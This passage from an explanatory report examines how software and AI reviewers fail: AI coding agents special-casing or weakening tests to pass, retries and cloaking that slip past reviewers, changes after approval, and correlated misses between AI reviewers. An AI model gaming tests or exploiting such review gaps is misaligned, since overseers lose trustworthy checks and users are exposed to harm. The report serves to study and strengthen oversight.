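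A machine reviewer largely does not tire. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat however many prompts came before the dangerous one. This shows only that its judgment is consistent, since a badly instructed model can be careless from the first case. Earlier approvals can still mislead a model that reads them. In some of the March misses, auto mode's classifier treated one approval by the user as permission for later, similar actions, which has much the same effect as habituation.

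Volume is also less of a problem, because a company can run more copies of the model. GitHub reports that its AI reviewer, Copilot, has completed over 60 million reviews. The cost of each review becomes the limit, which gives companies a reason to use smaller models or less reasoning. People also still have to read the AI's comments and decide some cases.

In another group of 44 participants in Yan's study, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and passed the other ten to the person. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of those seven. Escalation helps only if the person who receives a case can tell overreach from acceptable actions at least as well as the software that sent it.

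Machine reviewers are probably still prone to deference. A model can give too much weight to a passing test result or a confident explanation, and Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it was also given the agent's explanations and tool results. More computing power won't cure this deference, but designers can withhold such material or have the reviewer check the facts itself.

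Whether a machine can refuse depends on how people set up the pipeline. Auto mode can stop a command. Until recently, many AI code reviewers could only comment, but some can now approve changes. The machine-learning library PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Meta automatically merges low-risk changes to its internal code after safety checks, a risk score and an AI review.

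In September 2026 GitHub introduced an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count towards the number a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This gives Copilot more power to approve than to refuse. In a project that requires one approval, Copilot's approval can be enough for a merge, but if Copilot declines, a person can approve the change instead.

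## Checks that submitters learn to pass

A reviewer can study every submission carefully and still approve harmful ones, because checks can't detect harm directly. They rely on indirect evidence, such as a developer's declaration, a test result, a sample of a web page's behavior or the lines changed in a pull request. This evidence is useful only while it indicates whether a submission is harmful. Submitters who work out which evidence a check uses can change that evidence without making the submission less harmful.

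### How submitters respond to a known rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game. The reviewer publishes a rule, and submitters can then change the features it measures. Doing so has a cost *c*, and submitters do it whenever approval is worth more than *c*. The reviewer wants to judge submitters correctly as they were before any changes.

In one example, a school could choose its pupils by how many books their parents own, because research shows that children whose parents own more books do better at school. Parents could then buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

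Suppose the school admits children from homes with at least 100 books, a place is worth £500 to every family, and a book costs £5. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in, because 100 would cost as much as the place is worth. Any family that already owns one book can therefore get in, so the school learns almost nothing from the rule.

The school can allow for this by raising the bar to 199 books. A family with 100 books buys 99 more and gets in. A family with 99 would have to spend the full £500, so it doesn't bother. The school now admits the children it originally wanted, but the family with 100 books has spent £495 on books it had no use for. Dragan, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost to deserving applicants the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, the institution can't become more accurate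 without increasing the social burden.

Raising the bar works in this example because every family values a place equally. An unsuitable family that owned no books but valued a place at £1,000 would still gain by buying 199 books for £995 to get in. Platforms may often face this problem, since a fraudster can gain more from one approval than an honest seller does.

A better option is to measure something that harmful submitters can't change without giving up the harm. Hardt and colleagues use the example of a spammer whose message links to malware. Rewording the message is easy, but removing the link makes it much less useful to the spammer. They tested the idea on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and their rule beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. The test relied on their own model of how difficult gaming would be, so it doesn't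 show how real spammers would have responded.

### Labels that developers fill in themselves

Changing a declaration takes almost no effort. Apple's and Google's app stores display privacy labels that list the data developers say their apps collect. If a store accepts these declarations without comparing them with the apps' behaviour, a dishonest developer only has to tick a different box.

Researchers who make that comparison find many errors. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) examined 49 apps and found six that collected data despite declaring that they collected none. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. In 63.1% of the label violations it found (1,127 cases), the developer had left out a type of data that the app collected. Diagnostic data, usage information and device identifiers were the most common omissions.

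These errors may be honest mistakes. *AVP-Inspect* suggests that developers generally know what their own code collects but may not account for the third-party code they include. In its overview of earlier research, *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) reports that developers over-report as well as under-report on Google Play's labels. A developer gaming the label would have no obvious reason to declare too much.

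*PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 100,000 apps offered for both iPhones and Android phones, in which 60% had different privacy answers in the two stores. The comparison can't show which answer was wrong, and some of the differences may come from the wording of the stores' questions or from real differences between the two versions of an app.

A store can get better evidence by running the app and recording the data it sends. This takes more work than reading a form, and it shows only what the app does during the test.

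### Pages that look different to the reviewer

When an advertising system reviews the page behind an advert, it checks what the page displays on that visit. Advertisers can exploit this by cloaking, which means showing the review system one version of a page and real users another. In February 2026 Meta sued an advertiser in Vietnam, accusing it of cloaking (Meta, 2026). The adverts offered well-known brands at deep discounts to people who completed a survey. According to Meta, people who responded gave their card details, never received the goods and then faced recurring charges.

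A page's owner controls what each visitor receives and can tell the reviewer apart from a customer, so the reviewer may see a harmless version. Reading that version more carefully would not help. Meta says it now uses AI to detect this practice, known as cloaking, and can act more quickly on users' reports. Those reports are valuable because users see the harmful version.

AI systems that read web pages can have the same problem. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 10,000 of the most popular websites with two otherwise identical programs. The first identified itself as an ordinary browser and the second as the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users. Both received the same page from 74% of the sites, while 21% blocked the second program and 5% sent it a different page.

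Sites can show programs a different page without deceiving them. Some send programs a simpler version, and the researchers rarely found text written only for AI readers. Pages also change between visits because of new headlines and rotating adverts, so the researchers loaded each page several times as a browser to learn how much it normally varied. This step cut false alarms from 7.2% of sites to below 1%, and the researchers still found 97% of the differences they had planted in a test.

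An advertising platform could also compare what its reviewer receives with what an ordinary customer receives. This is harder when the submitter is an AI model that recognises tests, because the reviewer may have no unobserved behaviour to compare with.

### Tests that agents weaken

A test suite runs a program on selected inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. An agent that can see and edit the tests can pass them without writing a correct program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewarding coding agents, distinguishes changing the tests from fitting the code to the particular tests the agent can see.

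For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, and told the agents to follow the instructions. A program that did so would fail the tests, so an agent could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of realistic tasks involving many files, but only 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming puzzles.

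Those models are now old. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer Claude models on impossible versions of the short puzzles. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because all of Sonnet's cheats came from the 90 tasks with one false expected answer, where it added a special case to its code. It passed none of the 90 tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

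Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions prevented most of the cheating on a set of 60 tasks:

| Sentence added | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

The plain instruction had the largest effect even though it didn't mention an observer, so the prospect of detection is probably not the whole explanation. Sonnet solved about as many ordinary tasks as before. Ghosh used only 30 of these, which is enough to rule out a large drop in performance but not a small one.

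#### Giving agents another option

An agent that meets a broken test may have no honest way to finish the task. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models a tool for reporting broken tests and a written policy against cheating. The policy alone cut cheating from 23.6% of runs to 9.7%, and the tool alone cut it to 15%. Together they cut it to 5.3%, with no detectable loss in the number of problems solved. Two Gemini models did all the remaining cheating.

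The 23.6% rate is not typical of current models, because Gomez had excluded six models that rarely cheated in a first round of testing, and all the problems had defective tests. But the result suggests that some cheating comes from how people set up the task, and that a company can reduce it without retraining the model.

Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect when they let agents stop and flag a task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them preserved their performance on ordinary tasks, but they could still write code to fit the tests they saw.

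#### Tests in real projects

GitHub warns that some agents respond to a failed check by removing tests or skipping steps. It advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the checks until somebody justifies it.

Coding agents don't seem to usually weaken tests in the code that projects accept. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese and Salzano, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Those with agent involvement added tests more often than human-written ones, and modified or deleted tests less often. However, the comparison leaves out pull requests that reviewers rejected, which may include the worst attempts to weaken tests. Deleting a test can also be legitimate, for example when the project has removed the feature it covered.

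A more ordinary problem is that the tests often don't run all the new code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Moran (2026) reports that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java projects but only 27% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. In those cases, passing the tests is not direct evidence that the new code works, even when nobody has tampered with anything.

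Agents can write additional tests, but these rely on assumptions too. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits (saved sets of changes) involving tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other authors' commits. A mock replaces a real component, such as a payment service, with a simple imitation. Mocks make tests run faster, but an agent that misunderstands the payment service can build the same mistake into both the code and the imitation.

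Agents sometimes also change the systems that build, test and release a program. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studied agents' pull requests that changed both an application and this infrastructure, and found that between 43.1% and 56.2% were merged without human inspection. This doesn't show that the agents weakened any checks. But when a pull request changes the checks it has to pass, passing them is weaker evidence that the code is sound, and someone other than the submitter should review that change.

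### Homebrew's merge bot

Homebrew is a free tool for installing software on Macs and Linux computers. For each application, it keeps a short file called a cask, which describes what to download and how to install it. In 2021 Homebrew used a bot to review routine updates to these files. If a pull request changed only an application's version, the bot approved it, and the approval triggered a second program that merged it.

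On 18 April 2021 a security researcher reported that the bot could approve a change containing arbitrary code. According to Homebrew's *security incident disclosure* (2021), the fault was in a component that the bot used to read the difference between the old file and the new one. A submitter could write a change so that this component ignored the harmful lines. The bot then applied its rule to only part of the change, but the whole change was merged.

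With Homebrew's permission, the researcher demonstrated the flaw by making a harmless change to one cask. Homebrew reversed it, and users didn't need to do anything.

The bot's rule was reasonable for routine updates. The failure came from using one piece of software to read the change and other software to apply it. Testing the bot on thousands of ordinary updates might not have revealed the problem, because the programs could have interpreted all of them the same way. A more robust check would examine the complete file that the merge would produce and interpret it the same way as the software that will use it.

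A language model that reviews an agent's commands has a related problem, because it may interpret a command differently from the command interpreter that runs it. Anthropic's instruction to judge a command by its effects is sensible, but the model still has to predict those effects correctly.

Homebrew removed both programs, took away its bots' ability to change the affected repositories and required a maintainer to approve every cask change. It still relies on human review, with one narrow exception for its own program's code. Software can approve a lead maintainer's pull request to that code if the request has waited at least 48 hours without human review, has passed the automated tests, has been reviewed by GitHub's Copilot and changes no sensitive files. Most users receive the change only after a person publishes a new release, which limits the damage from a misreading in a way that the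 2021 design did not.

### A bug that nobody was hiding

A check can fail in the same way even when every submitter is honest. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced these symptoms to a change made on 26 March. Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save time, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices.

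The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole product, automated verification, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

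Another weakness of the staff trials was that employees were using different versions of the product from the public, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. As with cloaking, the people checking the product saw something different from what its users saw, but here nobody intended it. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

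Anthropic later reran its AI code reviewer on the faulty pull requests, along with the code repositories needed to understand them fully. The reviewer found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6, which suggests that access to the surrounding code was not enough for the older model. Anthropic did not report a run of Opus 4.7 without the repositories, so the results don't show how much they helped the newer model.

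The evidence is also only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about when it chose the repositories. A reviewer working on a new change would not know in advance which other code mattered. Anthropic did not report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised, so the result doesn't show how useful the reviewer would have been in March. Anthropic is nevertheless adding support for more repositories, which addresses a real limit of reviewing only the changed lines.

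That April, another change failed because the tests covered too little. Anthropic told Claude to keep its answers short after several weeks of testing had shown no decline in quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction.

### Feedback and retries

Giving reasons for a refusal helps honest submitters correct their work, as some of Apple's developers do after a first rejection. But dishonest submitters can use the same reasons to decide what to change next. Withholding the reasons is only a partial defence because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, outsiders can often learn a secret rule from the decisions it produces.

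In the ImpossibleBench experiments, agents' average success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83% when they could submit several times and learn which tests had failed. Their cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests also rose, from 33% to 38%.

Retries would weaken a reviewer even if submitters learned nothing from them. If the reviewer catches a share *r* of harmful submissions and every try is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries gets through is 1 − *r*ⁿ. In Anthropic's August experiment, auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 29.5% in three tries and 90% in twenty. (Claude Code normally falls back to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.) To keep the chance over twenty tries at 11%, the same as for a single try at the 89% rate, a reviewer would need to catch 99.4% of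 dangerous commands.

Real tries are not independent. The 89% comes from one verdict on each of 1,053 commands, so it doesn't show what would happen if an agent kept trying to do the same thing. The table compares four invented cases, all with a catch rate of 89% on the first try.

| How repeated tries behave | Success within 3 tries | Success within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated submission always gets the same verdict | 11% | 11% |
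| The reviewer catches half of the submissions 99% of the time and the other half 79% of the time | 27% | 59% |
| Every try is independent | 29.5% | 90% |
| The chance of success rises by 11 percentage points after each refusal | 53% | Almost 100% |

Resubmitting exactly the same thing to a consistent reviewer gains nothing. Submitters who use each refusal to improve the next try are closer to the last row. The reviewer can also learn from earlier refusals and become more suspicious, which could make later tries less likely to succeed. Anthropic's experiment can't show which of these effects would be stronger in auto mode.

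#### Limits and bans

Limiting retries reduces *n*, but it also stops honest submitters who need several attempts to fix a mistake. Sending the case to a person after a few refusals is fairer than rejecting it permanently, if that person has time to examine it.

Account bans make each failed try more expensive. Suppose a platform bans an account after one refusal, so the fraudster needs a new account for the next try. At an 89% catch rate with independent tries, the fraudster loses about eight accounts on average for each approval. Fraud is therefore profitable only if an approval is worth more than those accounts cost.

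Lenient bans lose much of this effect. Meta's advertisers could collect as many as 32 automated fraud strikes before a ban, according to an internal document that *The Wall Street Journal* found and AARP describes. At auto mode's 89% catch rate, an account that lasted until its 32nd refusal would get about four harmful adverts approved on average, compared with about 0.12 for an account that lasted only until its first. Because the 89% isn't Meta's rate, these figures illustrate the effect of leniency and don't estimate how many scams Meta approved.

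The price of a replacement account matters just as much. In February 2026 Meta sent legal warnings to eight former business partners that it said had sold fake account-restoration services and rented out access to trusted accounts. A fraudster who can rent an established account loses much less from a ban and may also benefit from the account's good record. Identity checks and suspensions of related accounts can make bans harder to evade, although they also burden honest businesses.

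AI agents have no account of their own to lose, and trying again takes very little effort. Limiting attempts per session doesn't cap the total, because the same model can make one attempt in each of a thousand sessions. The company running the agents has to count refusals across sessions to notice these repeated attempts.

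## Gaps between stages of review

Even a reviewer that judges every submission correctly can fail to prevent harm if what takes effect is not what it judged. A stage gap is a route by which something takes effect without any stage having judged it in its final form. Such gaps can appear when:

- someone changes a product after a reviewer has approved it
- the same content can reach the public by two routes with different checks
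- a trusted submitter or a standing permission lets submissions skip review
- reviewers approve the parts of something separately and nobody judges the whole.

### Changes after approval

In June 2025 a file reader ranked among the top three free tools in Google Play's US store. The app worked as advertised for about six weeks before an update added malicious code, according to ThreatFabric's *Anatsa Targets North America; Uses Proven Mobile Campaign Process* (2025). The code installed Anatsa, a program that steals banking passwords and can make payments from the victim's phone. The harmful version spread from 24 to 30 June, and the app had over 50,000 downloads by the time it left the store.

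The download figure includes people who installed the app while it was harmless, so it is not a count of victims. But those people were at risk too, because phones often install updates automatically. Anatsa could also cover a banking app with a notice about scheduled maintenance, which gave victims a reason not to call their bank and delayed the malware's discovery.

Google Play reviews updates and rechecks published apps, so part of the failure was presumably an ordinary false approval. But the update only downloaded Anatsa, the program that stole the passwords, which then ran as a separate app. A reviewer could have examined all of the file reader's code without seeing Anatsa's.

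A trial period for new products would not reliably prevent this, because a submitter can wait for it to end. Five browser extensions run by a group known as ShadyPanda behaved normally from 2018 until mid-2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*. An update then made them download new code every hour, which affected 300,000 users. From then on, the group could change what the extensions did without submitting anything for review.

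Some submitters make a product malicious again after they have been caught. In January 2026 Google removed a Chrome extension called AI Sidebar for stealing people's conversations with chatbots. It had over 300,000 installs by then, according to SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store*. The extension later returned. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* reports that its operator distributed a clean version from 22 June to 31 July, then made it malicious again. On 25 August it was still in the store, with 200,000 users.

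The submitter can change as well. The developer of QuickLens, another Chrome extension, offered it for sale two days after publishing it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it changed hands on 1 February 2026 and that a harmful update followed on 17 February. The same developer's ShotBird had earned a "Featured" badge in Google's store before it also changed hands, so its new owner had a badge that someone else had earned. Google is withdrawing the badge, though Bay says this is because higher standards across the store have made it less meaningful.

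#### Time of check and time of use

Computer scientists call the underlying weakness "time of check to time of use". A program checks that something is safe and later acts as if nothing had changed. In the classic example, a program with special privileges checks that a user may open the file called "report", and then opens whatever file has that name. If somebody swaps the file between the two steps, the program opens one it never checked.

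AI agents that use websites have the same weakness. An agent looks at a page, spends several seconds deciding what to do, and then clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the vulnerability by two conditions: the page changes between the look and the click, and the same action now refers to a different button or value. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks.

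The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine web pages they had built and five real websites. Three agents handled changes to the page's layout because they selected a button by its identity rather than its position on the screen. But all ten failed when a price or stock level changed, or when a time limit ran out. Some of these failures, such as entering an expired login code, would only be a nuisance.

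The gap can also occur between two of an agent's own steps. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 simulated tasks involving banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something an earlier step had read, such as a calendar entry, that could have changed in the meantime. This figure counts opportunities for failure rather than actual failures. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only *Mind the Gap* and one other paper on the problem, so there is little evidence of how often it causes harm in ordinary use.

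### Two routes with different checks

In January 2025 AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, reported that Meta had approved more than 3,000 pornographic adverts over the previous year. Users in the EU saw them over 8 million times. Many promoted dubious sexual enhancement products or hook-up sites, and some used AI-generated images or an imitation of the actor Vincent Cassel's voice.

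The researchers then posted many of the same images on Instagram as ordinary content, and Meta quickly removed them. AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) concludes that Meta has the technology to detect pornography but exempts paying advertisers from it.

Meta replied that it bans nudity and sexual activity in both adverts and ordinary posts. It said "we are removing the violating content that was shared with us" and that bad actors constantly change their tactics, according to Kowatek's *Meta allowed pornographic ads that break its content moderation rules* (2025). New tactics may explain why some adverts got through, but not why Meta caught the same images in ordinary posts.

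The comparison is good evidence that the two routes produced different results, but weaker evidence of a deliberate exemption. The researchers posted the images after Meta had approved the adverts, so its detectors may have improved in between. Meta may also have treated the accounts differently. If its advert system never ran the image check, there was a stage gap. If it ran the check with a higher threshold, the adverts were false approvals, which Meta may have been willing to accept because blocking adverts costs it revenue. A stronger test would be to submit the same images by both routes on the same day, from accounts with similar histories.

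The study also started from adverts that Meta had approved, so it doesn't show what share of pornographic adverts Meta blocked. Meta has since introduced AI technology to detect banned adverts at upload, according to Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM* (child sexual abuse material). That may have narrowed the difference, but only repeating the comparison would show by how much.

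Two companies can create the same problem without either relaxing its rules. Many developers publish the same extension in the stores for Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) examined 79 such extensions that Google had removed as malware. Of these, 43 were also gone from Edge's store. The paper found 11 malicious ones still there, with almost 134,000 users in total. They had stayed for an average of 551 days after Google removed them, and some had received updates in that time.

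### Submissions that skip review

Reviewing everything is expensive, so most pipelines let some material through without review. Platforms often give more freedom to submitters they trust or depend on. Meta, for example, allowed some large advertisers to collect hundreds of strikes. The risk is that platforms then extend the trust earned by one submission or owner to others that nobody has examined.

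Users of coding agents create many of the exemptions themselves by writing standing permissions, which let the agent run certain types of command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written one for shell commands. Nearly all of them had removed most of the check, perhaps without realising it. According to Anthropic, 5% of command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that started an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever program it receives.

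The share of users with such a permission was growing by about one percentage point a week. Users bypassed all permission checks in 25% of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had at some time either done this or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These figures overlap, and they describe Claude Code before auto mode became the default in August.

OpenAI's sandbox also lets most of an agent's actions skip review, but it limits what those actions can reach. A user who grants a standing permission to run Python is approving programs that the agent has not written yet, with no such limit.

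Auto mode suspends the broadest permissions until the user switches to another mode. Narrower permissions stay in force, and the classifier never reviews the commands they cover. Skipping review is reasonable for a command that can do only one harmless thing, but each exemption depends on the user having correctly judged the command to be harmless.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Suppose a company uses several AI agents to prepare a sales presentation, and a reviewer judges each agent's request separately.

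| Request | What the reviewer knows | Why it approves |
|---|---|---|
| Let an outside design firm read a folder | The folder contains slides and a logo | Nothing in it is confidential |
| Add a spreadsheet of monthly sales totals | The spreadsheet names no customers | The company publishes these totals |
| Fill the spreadsheet from the customer database so that it stays up to date | Both belong to the company | No data appears to leave the company |

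After the third approval, the design firm can read customers' names and addresses. Nobody decided to give the firm this data, and no agent lied or needed to intend harm. A more careful reviewer with the same information would still approve all three requests, so a higher catch rate on single requests would not help.

The third reviewer could have prevented the leak if its input had shown who could read the folder. Auto mode's checks on tasks that one agent hands to another would help only if the classifier also received that information. Anthropic has added a similar check for code. Before an agent sends code to a repository, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine for one destination and a leak for another.

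Looking for harmful combinations among past approvals quickly becomes impractical. A hundred approved actions contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A pipeline can instead check the state each action would produce, such as whether anyone outside the company could read customer data. That takes one check per action, however many came before. But the reviewer needs an accurate record of who can read what, and someone has to think of the check in advance. A check for leaked customer data would miss three harmless-looking changes that together disabled the company's backups.

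### Closing the gaps

#### Checking again

Platforms already restart reviews when a submitter reports a change. When the change is on a web page or server the platform doesn't control, nobody reports it, so the platform has to check again itself. Submitters can predict these checks if they follow a regular schedule, and checking often takes a lot of resources.

Jiang and colleagues built a second check for browser agents. It records changes to the page while the agent is deciding, and cancels the action if it finds any. They added it to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 of their cases. With the check, the agent avoided the wrong action in all ten runs of every case. A written warning to watch for page updates had made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and shortened the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13.

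The check cancels an action after any change it records, even if the action would still do what the agent intended. It ignores purely cosmetic changes, but many websites constantly refresh their adverts, which can cause unnecessary pauses. The main drawback of this remedy is therefore false rejections, which the test did not measure. The test counted only wrong actions, so an agent that stopped every time would also have had a perfect score.

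Another option is to combine the check and the action so that little can happen between them. Lilienthal and Hong did this for pairs of steps that their detector flagged as risky, which shortened the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. But the detector found at most a quarter of the risky cases. With all their remedies in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell only from 12% to 8%, or from about eight of 66 runs to about five.

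#### Approving an exact version

A pipeline can tie an approval to a fingerprint of the approved files, as ClawHub does with its scan results. If any file changes, the approval no longer applies. However, even trivial changes then need a new review, and repeated reviews can become almost effortless re-approvals, like those engineers described at Bashi AI.

The method also works only if the approved files contain everything the product will run. ShadyPanda's five extensions could have kept the same fingerprints while the code they downloaded changed every hour. A store can ban such downloads, but honest developers must then wait for a review before delivering an urgent repair.

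An approval can apply to a specific owner as well as a specific version, so that a sale prompts a new review. A review of QuickLens on the day of its sale would probably have found nothing wrong, because the harmful update came 16 days later. Its main benefit would have been prompting the store to examine the new owner's first update more closely.

#### One owner for the whole path

When separate teams run separate checks, one team can keep approving adverts that another knows are a problem. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 of these adverts, for apps that make fake nude images of real people, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Meta apparently did not use those reports when it reviewed the new adverts. If one person or team had been responsible for both handling reports and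 approving adverts, it would at least have been their job to connect the two.

That owner needs authority over teams with different aims, including teams that earn revenue from approvals. One set of rules for every route may also be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

No one person can be responsible for a whole review path that crosses two companies, but the companies can share what they find. When Chaudhry and colleagues reported seven malicious extensions that were still in Edge's store in December 2025, Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day, so it could evidently act quickly once it knew which extensions to check. Automatically copying Google's removals would be riskier, because Microsoft would copy Google's mistakes too. The researchers found 104 extensions that had returned to Chrome's store after being removed for malware. Google may have removed some of them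 by mistake, although others, like AI Sidebar, may have returned with a clean version. It would be better for a store to treat another store's removal as a reason to review the extension again.

#### Staged release and quick reversal

A store can release each update to a small group first. Suppose an app has 50,000 users and an update goes to 5% of them for a week. If the store discovers in that week that the update is harmful, the update reaches 2,500 people instead of 50,000.

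The harm may take longer to discover, though, because fewer people can notice it. If one affected user in 1,000 complains, a full release produces about 50 complaints and the trial only two or three. The other 47,500 users also wait a week for every genuine security fix. The trial has to apply to every update, because the file reader's first version would have passed it.

Quickly reversing a harmful update limits the damage if the reversal undoes everything the update changed. Removing the file reader from Google Play would not by itself have removed Anatsa from people's phones, because Anatsa ran as a separate app.

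ShadyPanda had other extensions, and those in Edge's store had more than 4 million installs. After the security company Koi exposed the group, Google and Microsoft told news outlets that the extensions were no longer in their stores, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025). Removing them from the stores doesn't necessarily disable installed copies, and it could not recover the browsing histories and search queries that one of the extensions had already sent to 17 domains.

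## Reviewers that miss the same things

Adding another reviewer reduces false approvals only if the new reviewer catches harmful submissions that the existing one misses. Correlated misses, where several reviewers miss the same cases more often than they would by chance, are a particular worry with AI because the reviewers may have similar training or even be the same model.

### How often two reviewers both miss

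Suppose two reviewers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of harmful submissions, and a submission gets through only if both miss it. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same cases. Then

joint miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study pairs of language models that judge the same claims.

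The table shows what happens when a pipeline adds different reviewers to one that misses 10% of harmful submissions.

| Added reviewer | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, independent misses | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| Strong, correlated misses | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Weak, independent misses | 55% | 0 | 5.5% |
| Exact copy of the existing reviewer | 10% | 1 | 10% |

A reviewer that misses more than half of harmful submissions can therefore add as much protection as one that misses only a tenth. But if either reviewer can block a submission, the pipeline also blocks any harmless submission that the added reviewer rejects.

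#### People and auto mode on the same commands

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people and auto mode judged the same dangerous commands, so the overlap in their misses can be calculated. Auto mode missed 116, and people caught only 6 of those, so both missed 110. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100.

The correlation is low, at about 0.09, but a weak second reviewer adds little even when its misses are nearly independent. If people had reviewed every command alongside auto mode, the share getting through would have fallen only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their misses had been fully independent, it would have fallen to 9.5%.

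A low correlation can also be misleading when one reviewer is much weaker than the other. The number of commands both miss can't exceed the number the better reviewer misses, so the correlation here can't be higher than about 0.14. The people caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so they helped least where auto mode needed it. Some of the commands may have looked less dangerous to any reviewer.

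### How common AI review of AI code is

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, looked for AI products both writing and reviewing public pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. They identified the products by their accounts and the standard text they leave in pull requests and comments.

| Agent-written pull requests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
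| All identified | 2,830,284 | 100% |
| With an AI review | 248,641 | 8.8% |
| – from the same product | 208,145 | 7.4% |
| – from another product | 45,269 | 1.6% |

(The last two rows overlap by 4,773 pull requests, which had both kinds of review.) The number of pull requests with an AI review grew from under 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. Products differ greatly in who reviews their work. Among pull requests with an AI reviewer, Copilot reviewed nearly all of its own, while other products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's.

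The product is only a rough guide to the model, because one product can run several models and two products can share one. More importantly, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb measured how common these reviews are and what comments they contain, not which bugs the reviewers missed. Copilot left 58% more comments per pull request on its own product's work than on other products'. One wouldn't expect that from a lenient reviewer, but the two groups of pull requests may have differed in size, language and type of project.

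### When the writer and the reviewer are the same model

The overlap is certain at OpenAI, because Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues expected its writing and reviewing to improve together, and were watching for signs that the model was learning to avoid its own checks.

They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value, which they define as

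P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. A comment is then worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. OpenAI accepts that its reviewer will miss some bugs under this policy.

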